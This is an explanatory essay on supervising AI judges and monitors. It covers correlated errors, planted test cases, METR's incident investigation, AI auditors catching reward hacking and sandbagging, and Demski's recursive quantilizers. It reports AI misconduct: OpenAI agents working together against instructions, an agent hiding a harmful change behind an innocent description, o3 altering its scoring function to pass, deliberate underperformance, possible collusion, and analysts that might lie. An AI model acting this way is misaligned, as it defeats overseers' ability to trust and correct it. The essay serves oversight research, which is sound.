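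In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues report that models that reward themselves end up exploiting their own judge, and that self-training works best where a program can check the answers. There is less evidence about separate judges, but they clearly have weaknesses to exploit. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that most people prefer a certain answer. Accuracy ranged from 97% for the best combination of judge and cue to 51% for the worst, and no judge reached 91% on every type of cue. The researchers inserted these cues themselves, but a model rewarded for convincing its judge could learn to write them.

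### What keeps judges apart

Using unrelated models works best against problems that one model inherits from another, such as preference leakage and subliminal learning, which both weaken sharply as the models become less closely related. It does less to reduce shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

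Diversity can also reduce accuracy. On another of Kohli's datasets, the panel was right 78% of the time, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. Chen similarly found that combining models rarely beat the best single one, though a varied group did better than a uniform one when its members were equally good. The best auditor can depend on the weakness being tested. *Chain-of-Models* found that a judge from the same family was not a sufficient check, but that no single outside family was the right choice for every type of cue. A developer may therefore need several auditors and have to test each one against every known weakness.

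Giving the judges different information may be a better use of the money. In Mahran's terms, an added judge helps only if it can tell apart cases that the others confuse. Asking the same models to think harder doesn't achieve this. When Kohli told the judges to reason step by step, their errors became more correlated, and rewording the question made almost no difference. A reviewer that runs a program learns something that rereading the code would not reveal. Running it takes computing time and works only when the task produces an observable result. Information from the user, such as what the program is for, could help in other cases but takes a person's time.

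Periodically collecting human labels can expose errors that all the AI judges share, unless people make the same errors. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to calibrate every combination of judge and model. In a test of remedies for preference leakage, Li, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. Changing the prompt didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap only to 15.6 points, but adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

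Labels are expensive, and AI judges can only partly reduce the number needed. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of correct labels needed by more than half. If an evaluation would take 1,000 expert labels without an AI judge, it still takes at least 500 with one. This limit matters most in nested scalable oversight, where weaker overseers evaluate stronger models.

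Measuring dependence is cheaper. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 labelled items, and Chen's reported experiments cost about $270 in model fees. Developers would need to repeat the measurement whenever they change a model or the type of work, as the conflicting results for Claude and Gemini show.

How much a developer can gain from these results is less clear. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that shared errors with one another or with the model under review, and accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than with a majority vote. Kohli tried other ways of weighting votes, and the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A method based on correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Kohli's methods didn't consider whether a judge resembled the model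 under review, which may partly explain why Kuai and colleagues got a better result. Weighting also can't recover a correct answer that none of the judges gave.

Disagreement is more useful as a signal to call in a person. In Kohli's main test, at least one judge disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and those items contained about 90% of the panel's errors. A person who reviewed all 681 could correct most of the errors, but would have to judge about two thirds of the items. They would still miss the 29 errors on which all nine judges agreed.

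### Does diversity survive as models improve?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so even if good models fail only on the hardest ones, that can't account for much of the trend. Goel and colleagues also doubt that different architectures would be enough to reverse it.

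Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, builds on both results and assumes that progress removes an AI model's individual errors faster than the errors it shares with other AI models. The 2026 experiments show that errors are still highly correlated among newer models, but each experiment measured the correlations at only one point in time, so it can't show whether they are still rising.

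If the assumption is right, extra judges will become less useful even as each judge gets better. In the earlier example, each judge erred 10% of the time, half of those errors were shared, and a vote among three cut the error rate to 5.8%. Suppose better models err only 2% of the time, but 90% of those errors are shared. A vote then cuts the rate to 1.8%. The panel makes fewer mistakes, but the second and third judges now remove a tenth of the errors instead of two fifths. This example holds the difficulty of the work fixed, but developers will probably use better models for more difficult tasks.

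## Who checks the highest level?

Adding more people or models to the highest level still leaves nobody above them to correct a mistake they all make. No algorithm can certify every possible supervisor, but a developer only needs good reason to rely on one particular supervisor. The developer could put a person at the top, compare the top judge's verdicts with facts, test the judge on cases with known answers, or get help from the levels below.

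### A person, or a fact

The highest judge is usually a person, which works well for questions about what people want. If the owner of a program prefers a slower version with clearer error messages, that preference settles the matter. But many of the highest judge's decisions are partly factual. Whether a program loses customers' records doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and the person with the final say may get it wrong. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, the people who researched a model's answers did no better than if they had accepted all of them.

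Facts can settle some of the rest. If a program crashes when someone runs it, it is faulty whatever the judges think. Formal proofs and measured outcomes can play the same role, but people still have to choose the tests, decide which outcomes to measure, and write down the property to prove. This is often a much smaller job than judging the work. Checking that "no input makes this program read outside its own memory" is the right property takes a minute, while checking the program could take weeks. But for a goal like "this program serves its users well", writing down the property may be as hard as judging the program.

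A developer can also measure the top judge's accuracy on cases that can be checked against facts, then rely on the judge in cases that can't. This assumes the judge is about equally accurate in both, which is doubtful because work that is easy to check against facts is probably easier to judge in other ways too.

### Planted cases

The tester can create facts instead of waiting for them to turn up. Rahman's economics working paper *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010, published as an article in 2012) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to check the till against the bills each night. Only Bob knows whether he counted the money, so Ann sometimes secretly takes some from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

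Ann's payments to Bob have to reflect how often she takes money. Suppose she does so one night in ten and pays the same for every correct report. Bob can then report "no mismatch" every night without counting and still get paid nine times out of ten. If she pays nine times as much for correctly reporting a mismatch, he earns the same on average whichever answer he always gives, and twice as much if he counts. The same applies to training a code reviewer on programs with planted bugs. If only one program in ten has a bug and every correct verdict earns the same reward, the reviewer can earn most of the possible reward by passing every program.

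Rahman describes many real uses of this idea. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, workers who check image quality occasionally receive images whose quality is already known. The tester doesn't need to be a better judge than the person being tested, because the tester knows what they planted. So planted cases are one of the few ways a weaker party can test a stronger judge.

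Developers can also use planted cases to estimate how much a judge misses. Suppose a developer plants 50 bugs, and the reviewer finds 45 of them along with 180 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found 90% of both, so there were about 200 real bugs and it missed about 20. But planted bugs can differ from real ones, as CriticGPT's did, and may be easier to find. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of simulated cases, depending on how the testers generated them.

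### Checks that run upward

In Rahman's main example, the supervised party helps to test the supervisor. An owner employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson, who can find out whether Friday worked but would rather not make the effort. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report this without looking, leaving Friday no reason to work. So the owner occasionally tells Friday in secret to shirk, and pays Robinson only if his report matches Friday's instructions. This tests Robinson without Friday having to judge him. The rarer the shirking, the more the owner has to pay Robinson for catching it. Rahman also shows that this needn't lead to an endless series of monitors. The owner can use pay to discourage any departure from honest monitoring that would show up in the reports. Any other departure produces the same reports as honest monitoring whatever Friday does, so it still catches him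 when he shirks.

A developer could copy Rahman's contract by secretly telling the code writer to put particular bugs in some programs and rewarding the reviewer for reporting them. The reviewer must not know which programs those are, because if the writer marked them with an odd variable name, the reviewer could earn the reward without checking the rest of the code. Rahman acknowledges that his contract has this weakness, since Friday could tell Robinson what the owner had asked him to do, though neither would gain by being the only one to break the secrecy.

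Collusion is a more serious problem in longer chains. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) studies guards who monitor one another, have no ethical motives, and can make corrupt deals with their neighbours. Under these conditions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. This result depends on the guards being entirely selfish, which AI judges needn't be. However, two copies of one model might cover for each other without making a deal.

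Three judges could also check each other in a circle, with A checking B, B checking C and C checking A. Every judge is then checked, which is impossible in a strict hierarchy. But A can influence B, who can influence C, who checks A, so a circle may be even more open to collusion than a hierarchy.

### Moving difficult cases up

Most layered systems in use pass difficult cases upwards, as in the hierarchical supervision that Shah and colleagues describe, instead of having each level grade the one below. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a medical version modelled on nurses, doctors and specialists. One AI agent decides what expertise a case needs, and another assigns expert AI agents to three tiers, with at most three in the lowest, two in the middle and one at the top.

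Each agent gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasons, and a yes-or-no recommendation on escalating the case. If any agent in a tier recommends escalation, or the tier agrees to it after discussion, the case goes to the next tier, which may refuse it and return it with feedback. A separate agent then reads all the opinions and makes the decision. Agents also review others in their own tier, so the levels are not strict. No other agent checks the deciding agent, and a person does so only if the system requests human review.

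With Gemini 2.5 Pro in every role, the tiered system scored highest on all five medical safety tests. On the four tests scored out of 100, it led the next-best method by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Only the largest lead, in medical triage, was clearly bigger than the reported variation in the scores. That test has 62 scenarios, so the lead equals about three scenarios. The tiered system was also over 3% safer than versions in which every agent had the same tier's role, but only slightly better than a single model playing all the roles in turn.

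Changes to the tiers showed how much the system depends on the lowest one. Removing the three agents in that tier did the most damage, and removing the single agent at the top did the least. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the number of agents removed differs. However, Kim, Jeong and colleagues also changed the order of the models. Putting the most capable model in the lowest tier and weaker ones above it worked almost as well as using the most capable model everywhere. The reverse order, which is closer to how people usually imagine a hierarchy, was less safe, probably because the upper tiers never see a case that the lowest tier wrongly settles.

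Agents tended to be more confident when they requested human review. Kim, Jeong and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but the confidence score refers to the agent's assessment of risk. When agents requested review with more than 90% confidence, they had mostly rated the risk as high or critical. It makes sense for an agent to call a doctor when it is sure that a case is dangerous, but the doctor may never hear about a dangerous case that the agents are sure is safe.

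Six doctors reviewed the system's handling of 20 triage cases, and with their feedback its accuracy rose from 40% to 60%. They agreed moderately well on whether each case had needed a person, but showed no consistent agreement on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest this was because the question was broad and the panel small. Still, if the final check is one doctor's impression of whether the system is safe, the result may depend on which doctor is chosen.

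### AI analysts with people above them

In a much larger test in late July and August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which many OpenAI agents had worked together against their instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged even one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

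The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of other agents. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The people at the top faced a smaller version of the same problem. They spot-checked as much as they could, but the excerpts were hard to understand without much context, and the analysts' reports often didn't highlight the most important findings.

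The team's best checks compared the analysis with facts from outside it. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed those times and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out whether the transcripts were complete, the team tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them, and concluded that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

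Other mistakes went unnoticed for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are more errors it hasn't caught. It believes a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them, but no person had enough time.

The team was also concerned that the analysts had biased its impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. The second AI review was therefore further from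 the team's own reading than the first. Shared blind spots are a plausible explanation, although METR found no specific evidence that either analyst was deliberately misleading.

Finally, METR couldn't rule out that its AI analysts had lied. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The team noticed no lies but wasn't confident that it would have. Using another developer's model might have eased this concern, but errors are correlated across companies' models, so it might have made the same mistakes.

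### How many alarms can people check?

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), written in response to METR's report, measures how well such analysts perform. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, tried to find the cases of misbehaviour that people had already labelled in an earlier METR collection of transcripts. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused, though Hall and Thompson suspect they would have complied with a different prompt.

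With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, which here means cheating on a test, and about 80% of the sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Every auditor recognized one clear case of cheating, in which OpenAI's o3 had altered the function that scored its work so that it always passed. The sandbagging figure is harder to interpret because in most of those transcripts, researchers had told the model to underperform and then edited the instructions out of its reasoning. Sandbagging that a model starts by itself may look different.

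A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but it creates a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts and 1% of them contain sandbagging. At these rates, the outcome would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 800 | 200 |
| No sandbagging | 4,950 | 94,050 |

People would have 5,750 alarms to check, of which only 14% would be real. At an hour each, checking them would take one person nearly three years of full-time work, and 200 cases would still go undetected. The company could make the auditor more sensitive, but that would produce more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible solution where catching nearly every case is very important.

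They are more optimistic about using AI auditors to estimate how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor catches a share t of bad transcripts, wrongly flags a share a of good ones, and flags a share f overall, the share that are really bad is

(f − a) / (t − a).

In the example, f is 5.75%, a is 5% and t is 80%, which gives the correct answer of 1%. Nobody has to check every alarm, but people still have to label enough transcripts to measure a and t. For rare misbehaviour, those measurements have to be very accurate. If the company believed a was 5.5% instead of 5%, its estimate would fall from 1% to about 0.3%. The method is much better suited to common problems than to rare ones.

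### What the person at the top can verify

AI monitors now do much of this work outside research studies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal use. It starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a form of planted-case testing.

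How well such systems work is less clear. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, defines monitorability as how well we can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, but the primer describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood by researchers. The institute's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

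Interest in checking the monitors themselves is growing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes validating and securing monitors among its ten voluntary practices. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to test claims such as "monitors cover every internal use". These evaluators would become the new highest level, and no one would evaluate them. But they would have much less to do than the monitors, because they would test a few claims about the system instead of judging every transcript again.

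The person at the top can similarly trace an alarm to the passage that caused it and decide whether the alarm is justified. They can also plant test cases and count how many the monitors find, or compare a sample of the analysis with outside records, as METR did. If an AI analyst chooses which excerpts to show, the person can confirm that those excerpts are real but not that they are typical. METR's team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to select at least one of its random samples, although a few lines of ordinary code could have done this.

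The person can't establish that the monitors missed nothing. If they check 300 randomly chosen transcripts that raised no alarm and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such transcripts contain misbehaviour. But in the example above, the 200 missed cases make up only about 0.2% of these transcripts, so a sample of 300 would contain none of them more than half the time. At a million tokens each, the 300 transcripts would also take one person about 15,000 hours to read, so in practice AI analysts would have to read most of the sample too.

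## Would it be better to merge the levels on purpose?

The checks described so far either add a new judge that nobody checks or cover only part of the top judge's work. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposed a single learner that accepts correction of every part of itself, including the part that interprets corrections.

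Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense of what one should do. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly even though nobody can state all the rules of grammar, the sentences they hear contain mistakes, and the adults who correct them are sometimes wrong. He wants AI systems to learn what people want similarly, from many kinds of evidence, none of which is final.

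### Learning how to learn

Training needs a loss function, which is a measure of error to reduce. Suppose a developer measures a code-writing model's errors by the number of tests its programs fail. The model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, so the developer trains a reward model on people's ratings instead. The rule for turning ratings into scores then becomes the weak point. Raters may be harsher just before lunch, and when they call a program "weird" they may mean unusual or bad. The developer could train a system to interpret ratings, but that training would also need a loss function.

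Demski thinks each of these steps gains something but also leaves people with a new loss function to specify, which they can't get exactly right. Because no level has a perfect loss function, he concludes that the system should keep learning at every level: what to do, how to learn what to do, how to learn that, and so on without end.

People can give explicit feedback at only a few of these levels. In a follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski points out that this would also severely limit learning at lower levels, since a system that is very unsure how to interpret ratings can't learn much from them. Lessons from one level therefore have to carry over to the others. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is useful at nearly every level, and so is a warning against manipulating the people who give feedback.

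### A level that nothing can correct

Some feedback is about how a system reached an answer. Suppose a code reviewer approves a sound program only because the author left a note saying that all the tests had passed. The verdict is right, but feedback on verdicts alone would also reward the bad reasoning behind it.

The easiest way to use feedback about reasoning is to add a separate component that learns from people's comments and adjusts the reviewer. But then nothing adjusts that component. Demski argues that without some special reason to trust the component's hypotheses, they are "just as often malign" as the ones it is meant to correct. He therefore wants whole-process feedback, which can adjust every adaptive part of the system.

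The system also has to generalize from this feedback, because people can't inspect every hypothesis it considers. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't do this. Suppose a learner has ten hypotheses, each with a probability of 10%, and three of them share a fault. A person notices one of the three and deletes it. The remaining probabilities must still add up to 100%, so each hypothesis rises to about 11%, including the other two faulty ones. To learn the general lesson, the learner needs a view about which kinds of hypotheses are bad, and that view must also be open to correction.

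### Choosing from the top 1%

Demski's proposal uses quantilizers, which his MIRI colleague Jessica Taylor designed and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer needs a value function to score options and a safe distribution to supply options that are rarely disastrous, such as the actions a person might take. It chooses at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, as ranked by the value function. If q is 1% and the safe distribution supplies 1,000 patches that human programmers might write, the quantilizer picks one of the ten best-scoring patches.

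A system that always took the highest-scoring option would be more likely to end up with one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. The quantilizer gives up some of the score in return for a limit on the danger. Let c be the chance that a random option from the safe distribution is catastrophic. In the worst case, every catastrophic option is in the top fraction q, so

P(catastrophe) ≤ c/q.

With c = 1 in 10,000 and q = 1%, the risk is at most 1%. Out of a million options, 100 would be catastrophic and 10,000 would be in the top 1%, so at most 1 in 100 of the options the quantilizer might choose is catastrophic. The true risk could be much lower, because many catastrophes will score low on a sensible value function.

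Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep it upright and moving. An agent trained on the score alone leaned forward until it fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers, trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better at the real aim than agents trained on the score. They also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations in the hopping task, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. A small q leaves little to learn from, because the top 1% of the 380 pinball games in the experiment is about four games.

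Carey also shows that a guarantee about average performance is more fragile than the bound on catastrophe. If there is no limit on how much the score can underrate good actions, the demonstrations might be acceptable on average only because large unmeasured benefits offset large unmeasured harms. The top-scoring fraction of the demonstrations could then contain the harms without the benefits.

### A tree of similar judges

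A single quantilizer still needs someone to specify its value function and safe distribution, but recursive quantilizers learn these too. In Demski's first version, each candidate is a program that supplies an answer to the task, a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction q. The quantilizer takes the value function from one candidate, the safe distribution from another and q from a third, and uses them to select a new candidate. This repeats until another round wouldn't change the mix of candidates.

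Demski soon saw that this had not fully merged the levels. Nothing selects the candidates that begin the process, so they are still an unjudged highest level. If they are malign, they could choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle, dangerous bugs, and then drop out of the mix. Feedback on the final mix can't count against them once they are gone. A developer could delete them from the starting mix by hand, but the system would learn nothing general from the deletion.

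His revised version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), works with question-answering systems. A user can ask such a system about the task itself, but can also ask it how to score question-answering systems, or which ones would be safe to choose from. Training goes as follows:

1. People supply the first value function and the first safe distribution. Quantilizing with these gives A(1), which is a distribution over systems rather than a single system.
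2. Distillation trains a faster approximation of A(1), called D(1).
3. The developer draws two systems independently from D(1). One supplies a new value function and the other a new safe distribution, and quantilizing with these gives A(2).
4. Distilling A(2) gives D(2), and the process repeats.

A system from the third round therefore depends on two from the second, each of which depends on two from the first, forming a tree with six earlier systems. The system that supplies the value function scores only the new candidates, and its own selection depended on a different system from a separate branch of the tree. So no system evaluates itself, although they are all the same kind of system and any could have held any position.

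Demski merges only the learning. In each round, a single model fills every position in the tree, so a lesson about judging can improve the judges of answers, the judges of those judges, and so on. Judgements within the tree still run in one direction, as they do under strict levels.

Separate branches don't guarantee separate mistakes, however, because both systems come from the same learned distribution and may share its blind spots.

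### Feedback that later rounds can reinterpret

Demski wants people to be able to correct the system whatever it has come to believe, but he also wants the system to be able to reinterpret everything they tell it. These aims conflict, because a system that can reinterpret any correction can explain it away.

He proposes keeping all the feedback in one pool and using it differently in different rounds. The pool includes answers to questions and people's verdicts on whole systems after examining their code or watching them run. The first value function applies this feedback literally, so if a rater marks a line of reasoning as bad, systems that reason that way score badly in the first round. A later value function may give that mark less weight on the grounds that the rater was too harsh before lunch. The process that selected this later function began with the literal reading, so people keep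 some control over which reinterpretations survive.

Corrections made partway through training are more of a problem. Demski acknowledges that a partly trained system could easily stop responding to feedback when it has high confidence that people are wrong. In the comments on his post, he suggests restarting from the first round whenever people add feedback, so that all the feedback shapes even the earliest rounds. He thinks this would take too many resources in practice and offers it as an ideal to approximate.

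### Risk that adds up

The bound c/q applies to one round, and recursive quantilization needs many. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one round is no more than the sum of the chances for each round. With c = 1 in 10,000 and q = 1%, the bound grows by 1 percentage point per round and reaches 100% after 100 rounds. Quantilization then no longer gives any reason to expect safety, though a catastrophe isn't certain. Demski raises this problem himself.

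Even 100 rounds is optimistic, because that figure requires each new safe distribution to be as safe as the one people supplied. If each round instead took its candidates from the previous round's selection, the bound would reach c/q², or 100%, after just two rounds.

The total risk could stay small if each round were much safer than the last. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every round, for example, the total never exceeds 2%. Demski hopes that better value functions would detect catastrophes that earlier ones missed, and he suggests requiring a large fall in risk at every step. But he has no argument that the improvement would be fast enough. The risk estimates would also come from earlier systems in the chain, and one bad estimate could let a catastrophe through.

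Finding a safe distribution is hard even for the first round. Suppose that of every million randomly chosen systems, one is capable and wants what people want, while nine are just as capable and coherent but want something else. To single out the good one, q has to be one in a million. The chance c of drawing a dangerous one is nine in a million, so the bound c/q is 9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Demski expects c to be larger than q in real cases too.

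He proposes starting from a system people already have reason to trust and choosing among small modifications of it. Disastrous systems then need to be rare only among those close to the original. But "close" is difficult to define. A modified system might give the same answers as the original except when asked how to score its successors, where it recommends a value function that will later favour acting against people. To exclude it, the developer would have to compare the answers of its successors too, and then of their successors, and each extra comparison makes it harder to find candidates.

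### Starting in the right place

Demski's broader hope depends on a basin of attraction, a region of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. If the first systems are good enough at recognizing and fixing errors, each round should leave fewer errors than the one before; otherwise, the errors grow.

Faults multiply quickly in the tree because each new system can inherit one from either its value function or its safe distribution. If 1% of the systems in the starting round are seriously faulty and nothing corrects them, about 2% will be faulty one round later, 4% after two rounds, and 72% after seven. To stop this growth, each round would have to remove more than half of the faults it inherits, using judges that may have the same faults.

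Demski describes how the outcome might depend on the amount of human feedback at the start. With very little, repeated rounds produce nonsense, and with a moderate amount, they may produce something capable and malign. With enough, the process falls into the basin and ends well. He would therefore alternate between adding feedback and running further rounds, but he doesn't know how to tell where the edge of the basin is.

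One commenter on *Learning Normativity* doubted that the scheme gains much unless the starting point is already benign "in a quite strong sense". In a 2021 review, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy agreed that a level that accepts feedback about itself ends the regress, but found that the result would depend heavily on the system's starting assumptions. Different self-examining processes could reach different conclusions about the same feedback. The reviewers still treated these as open problems for the research agenda, not as reasons to abandon it.

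A more damaging problem, which Demski concedes in the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, is that getting a system into the basin may take so much skill at aligning AI that whoever could do it would no longer need the scheme. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same criticism of iterated amplification. Demski replies that the scheme could still be useful if alignment methods improve gradually alongside capabilities, since they might eventually produce a system good enough to start from. That seems right, but it means recursive quantilization needs an early success in alignment to build on.

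### Can people judge how to judge?

Rohin Shah, first author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, reviewed the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. He doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, where they tend to overlook things that would be obvious in a concrete case. Saying that a program has a bug is easier than saying how much a reviewer should care about readability. Few people could say how a system should learn which complaints about readability to discount, and one level higher it is hard even to state the question.

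Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but he replied that people don't have to supply feedback at every level, even though the system must be able to use it at any level. A correction at one level also contains information about others. If someone corrects the way a system discounts complaints, the correction is an example of good judgement one level higher, and it is evidence against any judge at a still higher level that would have disapproved of it. Because one compact model has to answer questions at all the levels, training it on this example should change its answers at many of them.

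The system could also generalize wrongly. If people reason badly about high levels, the simplest pattern to learn is that judgement gets worse as the level rises. Demski wants the system to work out what people would say if they could keep more levels in mind, so he would have to teach it to do that too.

Shah also questioned whether so many levels are necessary. A model trained with a simple rule for interpreting feedback can interpret people with far more subtlety than the rule contains. For example, chatbots trained with a crude formula, in which a rater's preference depends on the difference between two scores, usually understand what a user means by a badly worded request. Shah doesn't expect any fixed rule to work for arbitrarily capable systems, but he thinks one could work for systems well beyond human ability, which developers could then use to help find a better rule.

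Their disagreement depends largely on whether developers would notice in time that a rule had stopped working. Demski argues that developers would need to know how capable their system is, and that its performance can understate this. GPT-3, for instance, imitated writers of very different ability, so any single output didn't show the most it could do. Shah accepts that his approach works only if developers can still fix the problem once they find it, and that a system that deliberately hid its faults could prevent this. Experience with chatbots favours Shah so far, but people can still check most of what chatbots say.

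### Hypotheses that rate one another

Merging the levels also creates a mathematical problem. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a hypothesis gains probability when it predicted the evidence better than the others. In Demski's scheme, hypotheses also include claims about which hypotheses to trust, so how much to believe a hypothesis can depend on how much the learner already believes it.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, A and B, and each implies that the other is the reliable one. New evidence raises A to 80%. If the learner then gives A's recommendation of B 80% weight, B should have 80%. By the same reasoning, B's recommendation then puts A back at 80%. The process settles only if both are at 50%, whatever the evidence. If each hypothesis recommends itself instead, any split is stable and the recommendations change nothing.

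Kripke's method of settling statements in stages suggests a partial solution. But it has to start from settled facts, and Demski wants all evidence to be open to reinterpretation. The learner could still treat some evidence as very probably right.

A commenter on *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* thought the engineering might be manageable. The system could keep a log of its thoughts, and one component could read the log, judge it, and modify the system, occasionally including itself. The commenter expected this to take a lot of resources and saw a risk that the component would remove its own ability to make good changes later, but thought both difficulties could be solved. Demski, who didn't claim that the problem would take years, worried that each of his requirements might have an easy solution but that the solutions might not work together.

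### How does it compare with amplification and reward modelling?

Demski modelled his revised version of recursive quantilization on iterated amplification and says the two are compatible. They differ mainly in the human's role. In amplification, a person decides at every stage how to use the copies of the model. Demski thinks this plausibly makes the system safer and easier to correct, but may limit what it can do, because it relies on people being good at dividing up problems. Recursive quantilization starts by imitating how people answer questions, then allows any improvement in the method of reasoning, including corrections of flaws in human reasoning.

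Some readers asked whether the person in an amplification tree could simply take advice on how to reason better. Demski thinks this would not be enough, because the people in the tree have to follow restrictions to keep it safe, such as not running an open-ended search for solutions, and every step must make sense to a person. An AI system trained on huge amounts of data may rely on concepts that no person has, which a safe tree couldn't use. Demski's own systems could learn such concepts from data, but they too would reject reasoning that they couldn't verify as safe, so they might reach the same limit after more rounds. Demski responds that if people could never come to approve of a concept through reasoning they would endorse, then no reliably aligned method could use it either.

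He says less about recursive reward modelling. It also breaks the problem of specifying a loss function into smaller problems, but it doesn't involve learning how to learn or aim for one system that absorbs information at every level. In practice the difference may be smaller, because Leike and colleagues allow all their agents to share weights. Lessons could then spread between the levels, though the scheme doesn't depend on this.

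Demski ended *Recursive Quantilizers II* by doubting that quantilizers were the right starting point. Besides the growing risk, he objected that each round rebuilds its picture of good reasoning from scratch, so nothing keeps the picture consistent between rounds. A quantilizer also selects single systems, when a collection of specialists might be better. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* restates the requirements without proposing a new design. Nobody appears to have built a recursive quantilizer, and the closest systems in use are probably meta-rewarding models. Those models share what they learn across three levels, but they don't give people a way to correct the reasoning at each level, which is what Demski most wanted.
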